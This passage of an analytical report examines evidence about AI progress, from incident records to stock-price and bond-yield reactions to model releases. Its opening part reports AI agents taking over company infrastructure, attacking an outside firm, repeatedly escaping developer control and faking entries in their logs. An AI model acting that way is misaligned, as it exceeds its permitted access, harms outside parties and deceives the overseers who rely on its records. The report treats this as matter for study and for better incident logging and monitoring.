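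By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. Evidence from later weeks is thinner. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in late November involved no new weaknesses, so the PHP flaws presumably didn't play a large part, at least in Britain.

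The episode is good evidence that AI can help people find serious flaws in widely used software. People directed the audits, so it doesn't show what AI does unprompted. The lack of mass attacks is weak evidence that the alarm was excessive, because a site owner who installed the fix within hours and saw no break-in can't tell whether she prevented one. Sites that stayed vulnerable for weeks would be more informative. If nobody attacked those either, the fears were probably exaggerated.

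### Why the public record is biased

The incidents the public hears about aren't a fair sample. Suppose one company has 200 incidents in a year, detects 40 percent of them and discloses 10 percent of those, so the public hears about eight. Another company has 50 incidents, detects 80 percent and discloses half of those, so the public hears about 20. The second company will look two and a half times as bad, although it had a quarter as many incidents.

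Companies have a lot of control over what becomes public. When Hugging Face published a 23-page report on the attack in late July, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement, as Fortune noted. OpenAI also set the dates that METR could investigate and had the right to remove non-public information from its report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions and praises the company's openness. But it also acknowledges that it made some drafting decisions partly because it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

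Incidents with an outside victim are much harder to keep private. Agents had taken over part of OpenAI's infrastructure by the end of June, but the public learned of this only because the investigation into Hugging Face led back to it. California says OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the other cases were. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic lists incidents in its S-1, the document it filed before selling shares to the public.

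Detection is also imperfect, and it may get harder as models improve. METR found that about 7 percent of the agent records it examined contained faked entries. The ones it caught were small tests, and it couldn't rule out more sophisticated fakes it had missed. The records were so long that the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read them, which they describe as often unreliable. On the other hand, a company that improves its monitoring will detect more incidents even if its models behave no worse, so a rising count can reflect better safety work.

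Dramatic stories spread furthest and tend to lose their details. Newport collected some of the early coverage, including The Wall Street Journal's "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares" and an Associated Press reference to *The Terminator*. Many headlines said the agents had gone "rogue", but when Scientific American asked the computer scientist Alan Woodward whether they had run amok, he said no. When the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced that 15 states were demanding answers from OpenAI, it wrongly said that the company had "released" the experimental model.

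After the attack, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst. To be useful as evidence of capability, the logs would also need to record how many runs there were, how much computing power the agents used and which safeguards were on. Without the number of runs, 80 losses of control could mean a rate of one in a hundred runs or one in a million.

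## What stock prices reveal about beliefs in AI

Share prices are fairly good evidence of which companies investors expect AI to help or hurt, but much weaker evidence of how capable investors think AI is, because prices also depend on competition, interest rates and risk. In January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost more market value in a day than any American company before it, after news that good AI had become cheaper to build. A year later, software companies lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value because investors feared that AI would become capable enough to hurt their businesses.

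### How AI news reaches a share price

The owners of a company have a claim on the cash it will generate in future. If that cash grows at a steady rate forever, the company's value is:

value = cash flow / (discount rate − growth rate)

Cash flow here means next year's cash after costs, taxes and investment. The discount rate is the yearly return that investors demand, made up of an interest rate plus an extra return for risk. Suppose a company will generate $5 billion next year, the discount rate is 8 percent and growth is 3 percent. The company is worth $5 billion / (0.08 − 0.03), or $100 billion.

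Investors then see an impressive new AI model and expect growth of 5 percent instead of 3. If nothing else changed, the company would be worth $167 billion. But faster growth across the economy should also raise interest rates. If the discount rate rises by two points as well, to 10 percent, the value stays at $100 billion. If it rises by three points, perhaps because AI also makes the future riskier, the value falls to about $83 billion, even though investors have become much more optimistic about AI.

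Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, used a more detailed version of the formula, with ten years of fast growth followed by slow growth forever. He calculated what revenue would justify OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. With a discount rate of 15 percent, OpenAI would need annual revenue of $1.32 trillion by the tenth year, but with a rate of 10 percent it would need only $571 billion. At the 15 percent rate, three quarters of the value comes from cash that OpenAI would earn after the tenth year. We therefore can't tell from the valuation alone which of these futures investors expect.

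The effect on a share price also depends on who keeps the gains. As Peterson points out, the developer of a very productive technology may earn little from it if other firms control the factories or distribution needed to sell it. Competition can also reduce the developer's share. Suppose AI can save law firms $10 billion a year. If only one company has a good enough model, it can charge most of that. If four companies have one, they will undercut each other until the law firms or their clients keep most of the savings. The model is equally capable in both cases, but AI companies' shares should rise much more in the first.

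### Event studies and the release of ChatGPT

Researchers usually measure the effect of news with an event study, which compares a share's return with the return they would have expected without the news:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Researchers often estimate a share's expected return from how the share normally moves with the market. When Nvidia fell 17 percent in January 2025, the S&P 500 index fell 1.5 percent. If Nvidia's shares normally move twice as much as the index (a round number for illustration), the expected return was −3 percent and the remaining −14 percent was the abnormal return. This slightly understates the effect of the news, because Nvidia is a large part of the index and helped pull it down.

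Researchers then add up the abnormal returns over a window of several days. A short window can miss a slow reaction, while a long one includes reactions to other news. AI companies also release models so often that the windows overlap. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) therefore estimates the effects of all the releases together, allowing several to affect the same day's returns.

The best-known event study of AI measures how stocks responded to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to judge which of 19,265 work tasks ChatGPT could make more efficient, and combined the answers with data on the jobs at each listed American company. Over the two weeks after the release, stocks of the fifth of companies whose staff did the most such work returned 0.44 percentage points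 a day more than those of the fifth whose staff did the least, or almost 5 points in total. The gap was not part of an earlier trend and lasted beyond the two weeks.

The more exposed companies went on to advertise fewer jobs in the affected occupations, and their profits rose. Investors therefore seem to have recognized early that ChatGPT could save employers money, when many people still treated it as a toy. But this was one event, and the two weeks also included new inflation figures and an interest-rate decision. Eisfeldt and colleagues adjusted for the market's general movements, though this can't rule out every other cause.

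### DeepSeek and Kimi K3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. On January 27, Nvidia's stock fell 17 percent, erasing $589 billion of its market value. The previous record for a one-day loss, according to The Edge Singapore, was about $279 billion, also set by Nvidia, in September 2024.

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, argues that investors reacted mainly to R1's cost. R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and science, but DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for a preview version of o1. DeepSeek also reported spending less than $6 million on computing for the main stages of training. That figure excluded earlier research, and outsiders later questioned the company's claims. But if good models really needed so little computing power, AI companies might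 buy far fewer chips.

Investors who sold Nvidia shares because of R1 had become more optimistic about what AI could do with a given amount of computing, so the stock's fall doesn't show that they lost faith in AI. Meta, which buys chips instead of selling them, rose 1.9 percent the same day.

They were wrong about demand for chips. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same period a year later. Taboga explains this as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of something rises when it becomes cheaper or more efficient. Nvidia's share price had already recovered by July 2025, when the company was worth more than $4 trillion, compared with about $3.5 trillion before the fall.

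In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a model called Kimi K3. The main American indexes fell by almost the same amounts as in January 2025, but different companies lost the most.

| | DeepSeek R1 (January 24–27, 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 15–17, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
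| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |

Kimi K3 was nearly as good as the best American models, but it wasn't especially cheap. Running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29 percent less than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Investors therefore had little reason to expect lower demand for chips. But Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that mainly sell models, had a strong new competitor. Alibaba and Tencent also publish models, but they have other large businesses, and their shares fell only about 1 percent.

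Taboga warns that these are raw price changes and that other things were happening at the time. In July 2026 companies were reporting earnings, investors were already reassessing chip shares, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again.

His list doesn't include Hugging Face's July 16 disclosure of the break-in to its systems, which came the same day Moonshot released Kimi K3. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares, so a reaction could have appeared only in other companies' prices, where it would be almost impossible to separate from the effects of everything else that week.

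### The software sell-off of February 2026

On January 30, 2026, Anthropic released plugins that adapted Claude Cowork, an AI assistant that writes documents and organizes files, to fields such as law, finance and marketing. The following Tuesday, shares of Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom each fell more than 15 percent, and shares of RELX and FactSet, which sell legal and financial data, each fell at least 10 percent (Zahn, 2026, *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*). An index of software and services companies lost $830 billion in value over six trading days, according to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*.

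The plugins can't explain all of this decline. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned* (2026) puts the index's loss at about $1 trillion, but it counts from January 28, two days before Anthropic released the plugins. WTOP's *Software Stocks Wilted After Claude Cowork’s Debut* (2026) notes that subscribers had been able to use Cowork itself since mid-January, and that Salesforce had already been falling for much of the past year. The case that investors were reacting to the plugins is stronger for Thomson Reuters and other companies whose products the plugins seemed to threaten directly.

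Most of the affected companies recovered part of their losses on Wednesday. On Thursday, Anthropic released a version of Claude for financial work, and shares in financial services fell, according to Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026). Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush, called the technology extremely impressive but didn't expect large companies to abandon their existing suppliers for it. He and the investors who sold may have disagreed about how fast customers would switch rather than about what Claude could do.

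A second wave of selling came later that month. On Sunday, February 22, a small firm called Citrini Research published an essay written as if in June 2028. In its scenario, AI has replaced large numbers of office workers, unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent (Fortune, 2026). Citrini called it "a scenario, not a prediction". On Monday, Anthropic published a blog post about using its coding tool to modernize programs written in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers.

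IBM's shares fell 13 percent that day, their largest one-day drop since 2000. Vlastelica and Ford, in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*, report that DoorDash and American Express, which the essay had discussed, each fell at least 6 percent. Uber, Visa and Mastercard fell 4 percent or more. The S&P 500 fell just over 1 percent, probably partly because of uncertainty about President Trump's tariffs, which Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026) mentions as a second cause.

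A 13 percent fall in a stock's price may reflect only a modest change in investors' beliefs. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion if its customers stay and $20 billion if AI lets them leave. If investors see a 10 percent chance that they will leave, the company is worth $92 billion. If investors raise that chance to 25 percent, its value falls 13 percent, to $80 billion, even though they still think the customers will probably stay.

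Even so, it is hard to say what investors learned that Monday. IBM had sold its own AI tool for converting COBOL since 2023, and Citrini's essay was openly speculative. "Now a literal work of fiction sends it into a tailspin," the market strategist Michael O'Rourke complained. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal of the essay within days.

A defender of the market could reply that an essay can change a reasonable investor's mind by pointing out a risk she hadn't considered. Finance experts didn't clearly reject the idea behind the sell-off, either. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports a poll that asked them whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services would substantially lower the value of companies with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 10 percent agreed, 29 percent disagreed and 61 percent were uncertain.

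*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) studied the days around February 24 and found the worst returns among companies that sell technical services AI could speed up. But trading volume roughly doubled for both those companies and a comparison group. Investors seem to have been nervous about a wide range of shares but sold most heavily where the threat was clearest.

*Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* reports that software shares regained some ground that week after Anthropic announced partnerships with several of the companies investors had been worried about. The partnerships made it more likely that existing software companies would share the revenue, without making Claude any less capable.

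### Why security shares are hard to read

Shares of the security companies CrowdStrike and Zscaler also fell more than 9 percent on February 23 (Small, 2026, *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*). Better AI could increase demand for their products if attackers use it, or reduce demand if it can find and fix flaws by itself.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, raised the same problem. An investor who fully believed Anthropic's description of the model could have bought cybersecurity shares because she expected more attacks, or sold them because she expected AI to take over part of the work. An investor who dismissed the description as marketing would have had no reason to do either. Both a rise and a fall in these shares would therefore be consistent with a belief that Mythos was very capable, and so would a flat price if the two effects cancelled out.

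### Jensen Huang declares AGI

On Sunday, September 6, 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had achieved AGI. When American markets reopened on Tuesday after a public holiday, CoreWeave rose 15 percent and SoftBank rose 2 percent, while Nvidia fell 2 percent (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

Huang's statement probably had little to do with these movements. Fortune counted two earlier times he had declared AGI, and Nvidia's shares fell 0.3 percent after the more recent one, in March. Gary Marcus pointed out that Huang also has a financial interest in saying it. Investors had better reasons to react to Astra itself. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that the companies most dependent on OpenAI had risen because Astra put OpenAI back in front after about a year behind.

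CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, has large debts, and debt magnifies movements in a company's share price. Suppose a company's assets are worth $100 billion and it owes $80 billion, which leaves $20 billion for shareholders. If good news raises the value of the assets by 3 percent, the shareholders' stake rises to $23 billion, a gain of 15 percent. A large jump in the shares of an indebted company can therefore reflect a small change in what investors expect from AI.

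Nvidia's shares fell even though it had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, more than double the year before. Luria thinks traders now treat the shares as a source of cash, selling them when they want to buy something like CoreWeave, so the fall is not evidence that investors were unimpressed. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that shares are "a giant pain in the butt because they reflect many different things". For example, he suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might end up like Uber and Lyft, which compete so hard that they earn much less than Google or Apple.

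### Have investors kept underestimating AI?

If investors had correctly foreseen how fast AI use would grow, companies that benefit from it shouldn't have kept beating the market, except as a reward for extra risk. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) provides some evidence that these companies did. The study uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models, to measure how strongly each listed company's share price moves with weekly growth in AI use.

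Borri and colleagues sorted companies by how positively their share prices moved with AI use. Between January 2024 and April 2026, shares in the top fifth returned 0.6 percentage points a week more than those in the bottom fifth, which would compound to about 37 percent a year. The gap was still 0.35 percentage points a week when the measure of exposure removed the influence of semiconductor shares, so Nvidia's success doesn't fully explain it.

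The exposed companies' stocks also beat those of the least exposed by 1.7 percent over five days around the release of frontier models. After adjusting for other known patterns in returns, the gap was 0.9 percent, which could plausibly be due to chance. In weeks without a frontier release, the average gap was still 0.34 percent, which suggests that investors reacted to AI's gradual spread as well as to announcements.

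At least three explanations fit these returns. Investors may have underestimated AI and been repeatedly surprised by its progress. They may have demanded a higher return because the most exposed companies would lose heavily if AI disappointed. Or they may have grown steadily more overoptimistic, in which case the gains are the early part of a bubble. All three would produce the same data until prices either held or collapsed. The first explanation fits the forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue, which were mostly too low over much of the same period, but 28 months of data from a boom can't rule out the other two.

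Stock prices seem to contain information about how AI will affect particular companies. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of data to measure how each company's shares move with the use of AI agents. Companies whose shares moved more positively with agent use later advertised fewer jobs. A one-standard-deviation difference, a typical gap between companies, predicted 2.1 percent lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.2 percent over nine. After Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025, the six-month figure was 4.7 percent, and the decline was concentrated in less senior jobs.

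Like the ChatGPT study, this suggests that shareholders welcome AI when it can replace a company's staff but sell when it can replace the company's product. The same study cites work by Green, Li and Papanikolaou, who found that companies whose products are easier to deliver digitally did worse around the launch of the Cowork plugins. A company can be exposed both ways. Better AI might let a software firm employ fewer programmers but also let its customers write the software themselves.

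### Why prices might be wrong

Until Anthropic's listing in 2026, nobody could buy ordinary listed shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, the two leading independent AI companies. Optimistic investors had to buy shares in connected companies instead, such as SoftBank for OpenAI or Amazon, which has invested in both. Amazon's share price depends mostly on its shops and data centers, so even a large change in the value of its AI investments could be hard to detect in the price.

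A private company's valuation can also be too high because skeptics have no easy way to bet against it. Suppose ten funds value a company at $100 billion, $200 billion and so on up to $1 trillion. If the company needs money from only two funds, it can sell shares at a valuation of $900 billion, although the average estimate is $550 billion. The other eight don't invest, so their lower estimates don't affect the price.

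In a public market, skeptics can sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. This is risky even for skeptics who turn out to be right. Suppose a fund sells a share short at $100 because it thinks the share is worth $60. If the price rises to $180 before it falls, the fund may run out of money to guarantee the loan and have to buy the share back at a loss of $80. Many skeptics therefore stay out of the market, even if they are confident that AI shares will eventually fall.

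Crowded trades can distort prices too. When many funds own the same shares, a small piece of bad news can make them all sell at once, pushing the price down much further than the news justifies. This may have contributed to the falls in January 2025 and February 2026, but it is difficult to prove without knowing who sold and why.

People who believe in efficient markets, where prices already reflect available information, reply that mistakes like these create chances to make money. Anyone who was sure that Citrini's essay was nonsense could have bought DoorDash shares on Monday evening for at least 6 percent less than on Friday. If enough investors had been sure, their buying would have stopped the fall. Believers in efficient markets can also point out that a later recovery doesn't prove the first reaction was irrational. In January 2025, nobody knew how much computing power AI companies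 would want a year later, so investors could have made a reasonable guess that turned out to be wrong.

The timing of the DeepSeek sell-off is harder to defend. R1 and its prices had been public for a week, including four full trading days, before Nvidia's record fall. DeepSeek had published the cost of training the underlying model in December. Investors learned some new things that week, including how many people were using R1, but much of the fall seems to have been a late reaction to old information. If investors can take a week to react to a model that anyone can download, they could take much longer to react to progress visible only inside an AI company.

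## What interest rates reveal about expected AI progress

Long-term interest rates seem lower than they would be if investors expected AI to cause explosive economic growth or human extinction within ten years. Yields on US government bonds have tended to fall around the release of new frontier models, however, so investors may still take AI seriously. Economists disagree about why yields fall, and it isn't clear whether the falls reflect more or less optimism about AI.

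A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding it until the borrower repays, so when investors bid up the price, the yield falls. The real interest rate is the yield minus expected inflation. It is easiest to observe through Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), American government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. Unlike returns on shares, TIPS payments don't depend on which AI company succeeds.

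### Why riches or extinction should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis.) Their argument has six steps:

1. People prefer a steady standard of living to a poor present and a rich future. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years therefore saves less now, or borrows.
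2. Someone who expects to be dead in ten years also has little reason to save.
3. If many people save less and borrow more, real interest rates rise.
4. Bond prices reflect what investors expect, because anyone who foresees a rise in rates can profit from it.
5. Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low.
6. Investors therefore did not expect transformative AI within that time.

This conclusion is about what investors believe, and they could be wrong. Chow and colleagues left open whether advanced AI was decades away or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. In an academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), they defined transformative AI as technology that either makes the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year or causes human extinction.

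The first three steps fit into one equation:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ² + p

Here r is the real interest rate and ρ is impatience, the return people want just for waiting. The growth they expect in their consumption is g, and σ measures how uncertain they are about it. Their aversion to uneven consumption is γ. When γ is 1, a person who becomes twice as rich gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar, and when γ is 2 she gets a quarter as much. Finally, p is the yearly chance of an outcome that makes saving worthless, such as extinction or an abundance so great that nobody needs money. (Chow and colleagues count p as part of impatience, but it is easier to follow separately.)

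In their example, ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1. Without uncertainty and p, growth of 1 percent a year gives a real interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. Ten years of 30 percent growth would make people about 14 times as rich, so an extra dollar would do them very little good. A saver would want nearly $1,500 back after those ten years, adjusted for inflation, to give up $100 today.

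Extinction risk raises interest rates more directly. If lenders see a 2 percent chance each year that no one will be alive to collect, they want about two percentage points more interest.

Uncertainty has the opposite effect, because people save more when they are worried about the future. With γ at 2 and σ at two percentage points, uncertainty lowers the rate by only 0.08 points. But if AI raised σ to ten points, uncertainty would lower the rate by two points, enough to cancel the effect of one point of extra expected growth.

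### Whether growth really raises rates

Chow and colleagues tested whether expected growth raises real interest rates, using long-run professional forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries and inflation-linked bonds from the countries that issue them. Where forecasters expected growth to be one percentage point higher, real yields on inflation-linked bonds were about 0.6 points higher. For ordinary bonds, after subtracting forecast inflation, the difference was only 0.2 points. When the researchers compared changes over time, a one-point rise in expected growth came with an average rise of about half a point in the real rate.

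If that relationship held at much higher growth rates, a rise in growth from 1 to 30 percent would add about 15 points to real rates. That is half of what the simple formula gives, but still an enormous increase. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, in which no country expected anything like 30 percent growth. Expected growth also explained little of the variation in rates, at most 27 percent and often only 1 or 2 percent.

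They also found that higher real yields in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The observations overlap heavily and cover only four similar countries, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent observations would be.

The best evidence on how life expectancy affects saving concerns individuals. Chow and colleagues cite studies from Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. They also cite a study of Huntington's disease, which shortens life. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college, a form of saving for the future. There is much less evidence on how populations respond to a danger everyone shares.

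The academic version also lists cases in which growth might not change rates. People may care mainly about how their wealth compares with their neighbors', so a boom that enriches everyone equally would give them no reason to save less. AI might also create new goods that people want so much that an extra dollar stays valuable however rich they become. A longevity treatment might be one such good, since someone who expects to be able to buy 20 more healthy years in 2040 has a good reason to save now. Expected extinction would still raise rates in both cases.

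### What a real yield of 2.9 percent implies

The ten-year real yield was 2.91 percent on December 2, 2026, according to *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (EconoTimes, 2026). That is fairly high by recent standards; the yield was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, just before Chow and colleagues published their argument. *10-Year Treasury Yield History* (Vizer, 2026) calculates that the nominal ten-year yield rose by 0.90 percentage points over the past year and that the real yield accounts for all of the rise.

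A yield of 2.9 percent is far below 31 percent, but investors don't have to be certain of transformative AI for it to affect rates. At a real yield of 2 percent, a bond that pays $100 in ten years, after inflation, sells for about $82. If investors come to think there is a 10 percent chance that the money will be worthless by then, they will pay only 90 percent as much, about $74, which raises the yield to about 3 percent. The table shows the same calculation for other probabilities.

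| Chance that savings become worthless within ten years | Rise in the ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points |

Even if all of today's real yield were due to AI, the implied chance would be only about 25 percent. If only the past year's rise were due to AI, the implied chance would be about 9 percent.

A boom that begins late in the decade would raise the ten-year real yield less. Suppose growth is 1 percent for five years and then 30 percent for five. If investors were sure of this, the yield would be about 16.5 percent. If they gave it a 10 percent chance and otherwise expected growth to stay at 1 percent, the yield would be about 2.8 percent, compared with 2 percent if they ruled it out. Rates like today's are therefore compatible with investors seeing a one in ten chance of such a boom, which many observers would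 consider an enthusiastic view of AI.

Other causes probably explain much of the recent rise. Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) lists worries about inflation, the Federal Reserve's credibility and, above all, the size of the government's debt. It also reports that government borrowing costs are rising in most other large rich democracies. Karoui's *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, written for the bond investor PIMCO, attributes the increase since late February much more to expected monetary policy than to AI.

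AI companies' borrowing can also raise yields directly. American companies with good credit ratings issued about $1.7 trillion of bonds from January to July, 27 percent more than a year earlier, according to the market analyst Ed Yardeni in Fortune (2026). He argues that demand for AI companies' bonds was so strong that the government had to offer higher yields to compete. Metrobank's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* cites analysts who partly blamed AI construction for May's sell-off, when 30-year yields reached their highest level since 2007.

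A rise in interest rates caused by borrowing for data centers is weak evidence that bond investors expect explosive growth. A company that borrows $50 billion to build data centers pushes up rates today whether or not the centers ever pay for themselves, and its lenders only need to believe that it will repay the loan.

### Bond yields around model releases

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks instead at how yields change around AI news, much as event studies do for share prices. The latest version (July 2026) covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

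Yields on government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. The news may have leaked, since some outsiders get early access to models, or something else may have been moving yields.

Many other things moved bond prices in those three years, so Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain the pattern. In one test, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and checked how often the movements were as extreme as those for the real dates. In another, they kept the release dates but shifted the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction.

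| Test | Window of 15 trading days on each side | Window of 30 trading days on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Random dates, all releases | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| Shifted yields, all releases | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Random dates, "faster" releases only | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Shifted yields, "faster" releases only | 3.0% | 12.0% |

The percentages are the chance of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect, corrected for the number of bonds tested. There is reasonably good evidence that yields fall over the shorter window, but fairly weak evidence that they stay lower for six weeks.

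The "faster" releases are identified using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier when 17 of the releases came out, and later when the other 13 did. Yields fell clearly around the 17 that seemed to be good news for AI progress, but did not clearly change around the rest.

This is the best reason to think that yields were responding to AI and didn't just happen to fall on those dates. Andrews and Farboodi also checked whether yields fell more when the forecasts shifted more. They did in the shorter window, where a link that strong would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time, but not in the longer one.

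Yields didn't rise around the 13 "slower" releases, though one might expect them to if bad news had the opposite effect of good news. This may be because these releases weren't bad news overall. The average probability on another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040, rose slightly even around these releases.

The result also holds when Andrews and Farboodi drop any single release. This matters because OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and the collapse moved bond prices for reasons unrelated to AI. But they found no clear pattern in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares. It would be odd if the same news changed investors' view of the whole economy but not of Nvidia, which sells the chips, although changes in Nvidia's profits and in the interest rate used to value them could have offset each other.

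### Turning a fall in yields into beliefs

A fall in interest rates after good AI news is the reverse of what most people would predict if expected growth raises rates. Andrews and Farboodi interpreted the fall using a simple model in which a single household represents everyone in the economy and γ is 2. In that model, the fall implies that the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points.

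The second number is twice the first because the formula multiplies growth g by γ, which is 2, while the chance p enters without a multiplier. Lowering growth by 0.049 points therefore lowers the rate by 0.098 points, as does lowering p by 0.098 points. Either change, or a mixture of the two, would explain the same movement in yields. Changes in uncertainty seemed to contribute very little.

An outcome that makes money worthless would hurt ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally, so a change in its probability, p, should leave the ratio of their prices the same. But that ratio changed at long maturities, so a fall in p can't be the whole explanation.

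Taken literally, the estimates imply that expected growth fell by 1.47 percentage points over 30 releases, which is hard to believe. Investors who started out expecting growth of 2 percent a year would have expected only about 0.5 percent after the releases of ChatGPT and its successors. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and some of the model's assumptions implausible.

Andrews and Farboodi have changed their interpretation since 2025. That year's version, published through the National Bureau of Economic Research, used only releases from 2023 and 2024, and readers took it mainly as a sign that investors had become less hopeful about growth or less worried about extinction. The 2026 version keeps that calculation but gives much more space to explanations in which yields fall while expected growth rises. Its main conclusion is more modest, that investors seem to take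 the possibility of transformative AI seriously. The change seems sensible, since the data are much better evidence that investors reacted than of why they did.

### Open models and shorter windows

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, a study by Columbia University economist Daniel Björkegren, found that the pattern changes when releases of open models, which anyone can download and modify, are also counted. The study covers 23 open and 24 closed models up to August 2025. Long-term yields fell by roughly ten basis points around the typical closed release, as in the earlier research, but rose by roughly ten around the typical open one. Across all 47 models, the net effect was close to zero.

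Open and closed models use similar technology, so AI's capabilities don't easily explain the difference. Investors might expect closed models to enrich a few companies, and open ones to spread the gains or lead more firms to borrow and invest. But Björkegren warns that the release dates may coincide with other market movements, and in some of his tests he couldn't clearly separate the rise around open releases from the general trend. He also found no meaningful difference based on whether Metaculus forecasts had moved closer or further away, which makes the split in Andrews and Farboodi's study somewhat less convincing.

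Another weakness is that long windows leave few ordinary days for comparison. Each window covers the release day and 30 trading days on each side, or 61 days in total. The windows for 30 releases add up to 1,830 days in a period of about 800 trading days, so an average day falls within about two windows.

In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) therefore used three-day windows. They corrected the date of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from January 2025 to December 2024. They focused on the natural rate, the short-term real rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed, and estimated it with four models.

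In the windows around 26 AI releases up to September 2025, estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points, about one per release, while the ten-year yield fell by about 100. A lower natural rate therefore explains roughly a quarter to a third of the fall in the yield, and the rest must have other causes, such as a smaller reward for the risk of holding long bonds. These results are only marginally significant, but they make it less likely that the pattern comes only from using long windows.

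The natural rate rose by about a percentage point or more from its lows in 2020 and 2021, even though it fell around AI releases. Christensen and Rudebusch regard the rise as a puzzle. News about government deficits explains only about a fifth of it. AI may have contributed to the rise on other days, since investors also learn about AI from earnings reports, spending plans and their own use of the models. A study of release dates doesn't capture the effects of that information.

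### Why good news about AI might lower yields

One explanation is that only some people receive the gains. In an economy growing by 10 percent a year, shareholders might get all the benefit, while workers, who keep their savings in safe bonds, expect their own consumption to shrink by 1 percent a year. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 2, the real rate that suits the workers is 1 − 2, or minus 1 percent. If these workers set the price of safe bonds, real rates will be very low during a boom.

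In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent but the safe interest rate falls almost to zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In that model, households compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, which could push rates up well in advance. Both models may be sound, but the predicted effect on rates depends heavily on who gains from AI and how they respond.

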